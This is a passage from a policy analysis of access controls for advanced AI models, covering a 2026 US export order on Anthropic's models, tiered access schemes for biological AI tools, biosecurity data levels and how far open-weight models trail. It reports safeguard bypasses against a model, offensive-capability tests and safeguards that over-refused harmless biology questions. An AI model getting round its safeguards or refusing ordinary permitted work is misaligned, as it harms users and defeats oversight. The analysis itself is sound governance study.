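Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but its claims were specific, and Amazon and the government could check them because both had the report. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the controls to end. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to hinder attackers, because they could have used other models, including a Chinese one that a letter to an American company could not restrict.

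Officials still had some reason to worry. Fable had the same abilities as Mythos, restricted by safeguards, so a broader bypass could have given the public access to them. On the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported "substantial progress" towards a bypass that would work for many kinds of attack. Anthropic said nobody had yet found such a bypass but someone probably would.

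Semafor reported that US officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Export controls address that concern far better than they address a weak safeguard, because American criminals can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as foreign ones can.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic says it has trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, experts in the department that issued the order thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted it.

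The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model. A stricter entry test involves the same trade-off, but it affects people rather than individual requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of Fable's return.

Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research and said it would help write a common industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this work.

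In the letter that lifted the controls, quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models" as well as these two. Commerce could require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The government also kept some influence that did not depend on a licence. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with officials to restore Mythos to its remaining American partners and its foreign partners. Four days earlier, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

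An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary the review is when the government may respond to a refusal with export controls. On 23 July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) said that the United States still lacked a trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of these models.

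### Checking the nationality of every user

Export rules work best when the exporter knows who the recipient is. A professor with one doctoral student can ask about his citizenship. But Anthropic was serving a product to, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people, and an email address and a payment card do not reveal a person's nationality. Location is only a clue, because many foreigners live in the United States and many Americans live abroad.

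Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that nationality controls could reach employers' internal tools and automated programs that send requests to the model. A bank in Chicago might have to find out which of its employees were foreign nationals and block them from every tool that used Fable.

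Even a good check would have left Anthropic exposed to penalties. Suppose 100 million of its users were foreign and the check identified 99% of them. A million foreigners would still have had access without a licence. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, so its only safe choice was to switch off the models for everyone.

The 26 June exemption was much easier to apply because it relied on a list of approved organizations instead of each person's passport. NIH's genomic data committees also work through institutions. But a list of 100 organizations does not cover members of the public who use a model on their own.

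Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That data might let it exclude only foreigners under a future order, but Anthropic would then have to protect the records better than OPM protected its vetting files.

The order did show that the government can cut off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, whereas PGP had spread abroad before prosecutors opened an investigation. All of Fable's users lost access, including the Americans whom the order was not meant to exclude. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Nobody seems to have estimated the total harm.

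### Allies that depend on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to the best AI models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. Most countries have to get that access from the United States or China, and the June order showed that a government can withdraw it in days, even from its allies. They compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with the United States.

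Théodore Christakis, a law professor, rejects part of this interpretation. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The distinction matters for judging how likely another shutdown is, though it offers less comfort to a hospital that has already lost access.

Few countries could build a comparable model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, share the cost of regional projects and run open-weight models on their own computers.

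An open-weight model that a country has already downloaded is much harder for a foreign government to withdraw, but it may be less capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release, attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. China could also stop its companies from releasing later versions.

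Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger to dependent countries is mostly in the future. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and a country can fix those without a foreign AI model.

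## Why controls on items and datasets transfer poorly to general-purpose AI

In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary restricted two AI models by name, without specifying which abilities he wanted to control. A narrower order would have been hard to write because finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming. Officials can describe a pathogen, a drug or a set of patient records precisely enough to put it on a list, but they can't do the same for all the knowledge in a general-purpose model. However, a company that keeps its model on its own computers can supervise users more closely than any pathogen regulator can.

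### Abilities that are hard to list

A select agent has a name, so a laboratory can check whether it holds one, but a model's dangerous abilities overlap with abilities that people use every day. The knowledge that lets a model explain antibodies to a student could also help someone make a virus that escapes them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a finding by Götting and colleagues that leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

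Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Wybitul notes that dangerous abilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of erasing it.

Leaving data out of training looks more promising, at least for models built specifically for biology. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two examples. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, which models genomes, predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. So a list can work if it names kinds of training data rather than abilities.

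However, some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Many such sequences are already public. Excluding them from a model's training data is a weak safeguard if anyone who downloads the model can train it on them later.

### Questions that do not reveal a purpose

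A registered laboratory has to describe its work in advance, but a chatbot user just types a question. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but an attacker might want it too, and could claim to be a vaccine designer. A company that judges such questions only by their wording will refuse some honest people and answer some dangerous ones. An attacker can also split a project into many questions that each look harmless.

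Wybitul proposes that companies check the user as well as the question. Experts would sort a model's possible answers into categories by subject and risk. Anyone could see basic biology, some laboratory protocols would require an identity check, and the riskiest knowledge would require a credential such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens. For each answer, a classifier would identify the category and the system would look up the user's credentials. If the user lacked the required credential, the system could refuse and explain how to get it. If the classifier was unsure, the system could keep a more detailed log or hold the answer for review.

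His best argument concerns questions that companies already refuse to answer. A virologist who is refused today could get an answer by being checked, and a user who did not want to be checked would be no worse off. But this is true only if the company keeps the same list of restricted subjects. Once it has a checking system, it can easily require checks for more subjects, and it has the same reason to do so as the DEA has to ask for another document.

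The proposal is also untested. Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest scientists need, and that some countries may not issue suitable credentials. A credential is weak evidence of intent. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, the attacker would have qualified for the highest category.

A company can learn more from a user's behaviour over time than from one question. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that even the number or pattern of requests could reveal unusual use. Spotting this requires a log of requests, which the company has only if it runs the model itself.

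### A billion users

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had US government approval to work with select agents. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, more than 100,000 times as many. No government has ever vetted a population of that size. Almost everyone in the older regimes also has the backing of an employer or university, while most people use ChatGPT as individuals.

Companies don't need to vet everyone, because most people never ask about anything dangerous. Using Anthropic's published usage data, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. He also estimates that a commercial identity check costs less than $2 a person. If 1% of a billion users wanted access to restricted biology, checking their identities would cost less than $20 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

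But that would still be ten million people, nearly twice as many as were eligible for US security clearances or sensitive posts in 2022. An identity check is much less thorough than a clearance investigation. It confirms who someone is, which may deter misuse and help the police afterwards, but it doesn't show what the person intends. If the company added a check on intent that wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, it would have about 100,000 people to investigate, nearly all of them innocent.

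### Weights that nobody can recall

An inspector can order a laboratory to destroy its anthrax, but Carter and Butchello write that once a company has published a model's weights, some version will probably always be available. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Genomic databases already have this problem with downloaded files, and a licence that forbids sharing still relies on users to keep their word. Carter and Butchello suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking a box, which may make honest people more careful. They also point out that a developer can release only parts of a model, such as its code. Other scientists can then examine its methods, but they can't reproduce its abilities without the training data and the money to repeat the training. Withholding the rest of the model works only while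 training remains expensive.

### How far open models trail

A company that restricts its own model cannot stop others from publishing a similar one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on its index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April, scored about 152, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored about 159.

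The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for an earlier group of models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in AISI's tests, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. None of these figures measures the lag in virology.

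If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, restricting the first closed model to reach it delays wider access by only a few months. Most older regimes process applications too slowly to work within that window. At CSDR, the clinical trial data platform, the median wait for access was 190 days. Someone who waited that long for a restricted AI model might find an equally capable one free to download before the company replied.

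Restrictions stay useful for longer when safety depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers. Closed models keep improving, so defenders with the newest one can stay a few months ahead of attackers who rely on downloadable models. But defenders have to use that time well. In October 2026 Epoch reported using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases before the security fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

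### What a hosted model allows

A company that hosts an AI model can log every request, refuse individual ones, and close an account immediately. Pathogen inspectors have no comparable power. They can count vials and read a laboratory's records, but they don't see each experiment as it happens, and they can't make the same culture dangerous for one scientist and harmless for another.

AI companies can let some users do more than others with the same model, whereas a pharmacist would need two different drugs. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, but its safeguards let vetted users do more in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

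A company can also correct a bad rule quickly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent users' questions in some areas, including biology and chemistry, to an older model, and AI researchers complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that in August Anthropic changed the biology safeguards so that they diverted about 85% fewer questions. The size of the change suggests that the original safeguards diverted many harmless questions. The fix took about two months, whereas the DEA missed a six-month deadline to issue rules that Congress had ordered.

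Under this control, users lose access if the company or a government switches the model off, as happened to everyone who used Fable in June. Wybitul warns that linking people's identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. For scientists, the logged requests might include unpublished ideas as well as personal details.

Carter and Butchello point out that a freely downloadable model may be useless to someone without the computers or programming skills to run it. A good online service removes the need for both, so a hosted model with a simple identity check may reach more scientists than an open one.

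In the strictest version of hosting, even approved users cannot run the model themselves. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics spread through the American population. Federal agencies ask for a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run the model and brief them on the results. This is very secure, but the model needs so much computing power that the staff run few scenarios. They also struggle to publish their findings, because few journals accept work based on a model that nobody else can examine.

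### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello's January 2026 framework for NTI combines these ideas. It sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four levels of risk and does not cover general chatbots.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
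| 2, low | Models many kinds of protein or genome, but nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new experiments on what their variants do | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

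To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, a scientist normally needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If access also requires a reason to use the tool, the developer confirms her identity by video call or official document and looks for evidence that she works in science, such as publications. If access is for a specific project, the developer also checks her grant or asks a colleague about her plans.

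Carter and Butchello borrowed these checks from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies are stricter with customers who order sequences resembling those of pathogens, and often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature. The lighter checks are reasonable for software, because someone who gets a dangerous design from a model still has to make it.

The levels depend on judgments that many developers are not equipped to make. A tool belongs at a higher level if it relies on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Assessing a tool properly also requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, which few academic laboratories have. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this and offer their examples as a starting point.

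In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia likes the framework but doubts that academic laboratories will adopt it. Universities promote scientists partly for publishing software that anyone can use, and it took years to persuade promotion committees to count such work at all. Most committees would give little credit for a restricted tool, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host it. Turner is probably right unless funders pay for the hosting, as Carter and Butchello recommend, and universities change how they judge the work.

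### One virologist and three designs

Suppose a virologist at a small institute in Uganda is helping to design a coronavirus vaccine. She wants to know which parts of the virus's surface protein are likely to change in ways that weaken the vaccine's protection. Her request is legitimate, but the answer could also help someone make the virus harder to control.

If the model has open weights, a researcher can download it and ask her question without delay. She can also train it further on her own unpublished data without showing the data to a company, but she needs a powerful enough computer and someone who can run the software. A person with bad intentions can do the same, and nobody will know that either of them asked.

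Under a vetted download, she applies to the developer. At NTI's highest level, she shows identification, a list of publications and proof of her grant, and names a colleague who knows the project. She signs a licence that forbids her to share the model. If the developer has never heard of her institute, approval may take weeks of correspondence. Once she has the file, she has as much freedom as with an open model. The developer knows who has copies but not what anyone does with them. If a student copies the file to a laptop and loses the laptop, the developer cannot get the file back, and each additional approved user makes such a leak more likely.

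When a company hosts the model, a researcher can open an account and ask ordinary questions immediately. The company checks her identity and institution only when she wants restricted answers about viruses, and then adds a permission to her account. It can limit the permission to her subject and cancel it if she changes jobs. If a thief steals her password and starts asking about toxins instead of vaccines, the company might notice, although a careful thief could go undetected for some time.

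The hosted design is the best compromise for this request, if she can get permission. It lets the company give her a useful answer without giving the same answer to everyone. But a foreign company decides whether her institute is respectable enough, and if it refused, she would be worse off than with an open model.

### Access programmes in use

A real virologist in Uganda could not have used OpenAI's specialized biology model when it launched in April. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI initially limited access to business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure setting. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes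 a separate scheme for vetted organizations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. But the programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. These agreements give the company someone to hold responsible, much as a university official's required signature on a request for genomic data does for NIH. Requiring an agreement also favours institutions that can afford a contract and the staff to manage it.

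Cyber defence programmes are larger. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its later programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's general models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models. By September, OpenAI reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces.

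These numbers show that a company can vet users on a much larger scale than the pathogen programme vets organizations. They don't show how many applicants OpenAI refused, how long the others waited, or how many approved defenders use the models. As the clinical trial platforms showed, a regime can approve almost every applicant and still reach few of the people it is meant to serve.

OpenAI also lets some approved security companies use its restricted models on behalf of their customers. It says that these customers get no direct access to the models, and that safeguards can include identity checks, logs and limits on which systems the security company may test. A town's water utility could therefore get help without going through vetting itself.

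### Five levels for pathogen data

In 2026, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), which would control data before anyone trains a model on it. The proposal sorts new biological data into five levels by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None required |
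| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive in the environment or evade tests | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

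For the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments. They could train models on the data there, but the rules would stop them from taking out the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. A rule that covered only the data would let them take those weights. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data, and a scientist who exported the model would take some of that data's value with her.

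An international group of over 100 researchers wants stricter limits on the sensitive biological data that AI developers can use for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The argument for restricting data is that producing it takes expensive experiments and skilled people, whereas computing power is increasingly easy to get. Good data controls would also make it safer to release some models openly, because people who downloaded them would lack the data needed to restore the dangerous abilities.

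Bloomfield and colleagues base their levels on two assumptions. The first is that a model learns abilities closely related to the information in its training data. The second is that experiments showing what a virus does are particularly important, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how well a virus will spread or how sick it will make people. But they note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalize far enough from sequences, the levels will be in the wrong order, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would need to revise them.

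The definitions are also too vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older US policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, then use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want a new, independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the definitions into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

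The controls would cover only new data. They would also need support from every country with major biology laboratories, since one country could undermine them by publishing what the others restrict. Developers train general-purpose models on textbooks, papers and websites as well as experimental data, so restricting a new dataset won't remove what a model has learned from 50 years of published virology.

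### The outbreak problem

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner asks what the data levels would have done in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such findings to choose vaccine designs. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March.

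Turner thinks much of that early research might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4, because it showed how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and avoid antibodies. The genome would probably have been BDL-1, so scientists could still have got it fairly easily through a logged system. The experiments that followed would have been delayed more.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak, and their related article in *Science* suggests that expert panels could make such exceptions. Turner replies that these exceptions would be hardest to make at the start of an outbreak. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, and a panel might not have met by the time vaccine designers needed the data.

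The government could act faster by lifting the restrictions automatically once doctors confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, and letting the panel decide later whether to restore them. The 30-day notice for Schedule I research uses a similar default, but the DEA can still stop a drug study after it starts, whereas nobody can recall data that has spread around the world. A temporary measure could instead give every recognized public health laboratory immediate access through the logged system, with full publication once the panel agreed. That would help most vaccine designers, but not an unknown scientist with an unexpected good idea.

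### Which older rules suit which models

The older regimes fit narrow biological tools best. Experts can say what such a tool does, and relatively few people need the most dangerous ones. A committee can therefore compare a scientist's project with the tool's risks, as NIH's committees compare projects with what patients consented to. Where possible, the developer should host the tool instead of relying on a contract. A register of approved copies would help investigators if one leaked, although it could not show who had made further copies.

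Rules for hosted general models should borrow more from how older regimes supervise users after approving them. Continuous vetting, graduated permissions and quick suspension all suit a service that already keeps logs. The pharmacy rule for emergencies would also work well. A company could give an unfamiliar virologist a few restricted answers immediately and require the paperwork within a week. The company should also publish its refusals and waiting times and allow appeals. These measures would cost little compared with running the model.

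Requiring detailed advance approval for each project works poorly for general-purpose AI models, because a scientist may not know what she needs to ask until she sees the previous answer. Rules based on nationality also work poorly for a service with so many individual users.

For open-weight models, almost all the useful controls come before release. A developer can leave dangerous data out of training, test the model, or host it for a few months and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Rules about who may have the model have little force after release, because the developer no longer controls who gets a copy.

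Software embargoes are a better precedent here than pathogen registration. Companies that share flaws early know the secret won't last, and try to protect as many customers as they can before the patch comes out. AI companies could make similar use of the time before open-weight models catch up, by giving hospitals, software makers and vaccine laboratories early access to a closed model so they can prepare for the day when anyone can download something similar. Unlike a Microsoft patch, the comparable open-weight model has no published release date, so defenders would have to plan around an average lag of a few months.
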